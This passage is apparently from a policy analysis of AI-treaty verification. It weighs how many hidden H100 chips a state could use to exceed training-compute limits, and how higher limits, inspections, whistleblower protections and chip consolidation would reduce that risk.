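These times assume the worst case, in which the state has kept every missing chip working and is running them all together. It would also need a building, about 30 megawatts of power and engineers who could keep the work secret. Real training runs do not scale ideally, but a run ten times slower would still take less than four days.

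The drafters deliberately set the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, so reaching it would not be a disaster in itself. But a state with 30,000 hidden chips would reach it in about nine hours and would have no reason to stop there. In the 90 days between two updates of the register, it could perform about $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or about 230 times the limit.

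If every unresolved chip counted as a violation, states with large stocks would almost always be in violation, since nobody is likely to account for 99.998 percent of a million chips. A finding of violation would then no longer help other governments tell a state that is cheating from one with ordinary losses.

### Making small errors matter less

One response is to set the training limit higher. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above $10^{25}$ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre, in separate proposals, would ban it above $10^{27}$. If all three proposals count operations the same way, 30,000 H100s would need almost four days to reach $10^{25}$ and about 13 months to reach $10^{27}$. With 1,500 H100s, reaching $10^{27}$ would take 21 years, so an error of 0.15 percent would be much easier to tolerate.

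A higher limit is safe only if training below it stays harmless. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, 30,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in about six weeks instead of 13 months. The draft would restrict AI research partly to stop that progress, and its drafters admit the restriction is controversial.

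Inspectors could look for signs of a secret project instead of relying on the count. A single site with 30,000 H100s would be fairly easy to spot, but Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training between distant sites with little loss. The people may be harder to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Under their proposed treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

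If these methods would expose a secret project 80 percent of the time, an observer who was 20 percent sure that one existed should be about 5 percent sure after a search finds nothing. The methods would also have to work quickly. Daley writes that if a treaty body detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it "provides information, not a warning". He would aim to detect serious cheating early enough for other governments to respond, and doesn't expect anyone to prove the negative.

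Bringing chips together early would reduce the error itself. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes this step. With the chips in a limited number of monitored buildings, inspectors could record failures as they happened and watch broken chips being destroyed, so few chips would be in dispute later. Scher and colleagues also consider centralising in stages, with 10 days to declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. That would suit a new inspectorate with few staff, but it would give states more time to hide smaller clusters.

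Some governments would have a military reason to resist consolidation. Chips in a few known buildings are easier to disable. The drafters count this as an advantage, but a state that feared an attack might want to keep some chips elsewhere. Consolidation would also not account for chips that disappeared before the treaty. If the census had left 60,000 chips unexplained, they would remain so even after every other chip had moved into a monitored building.
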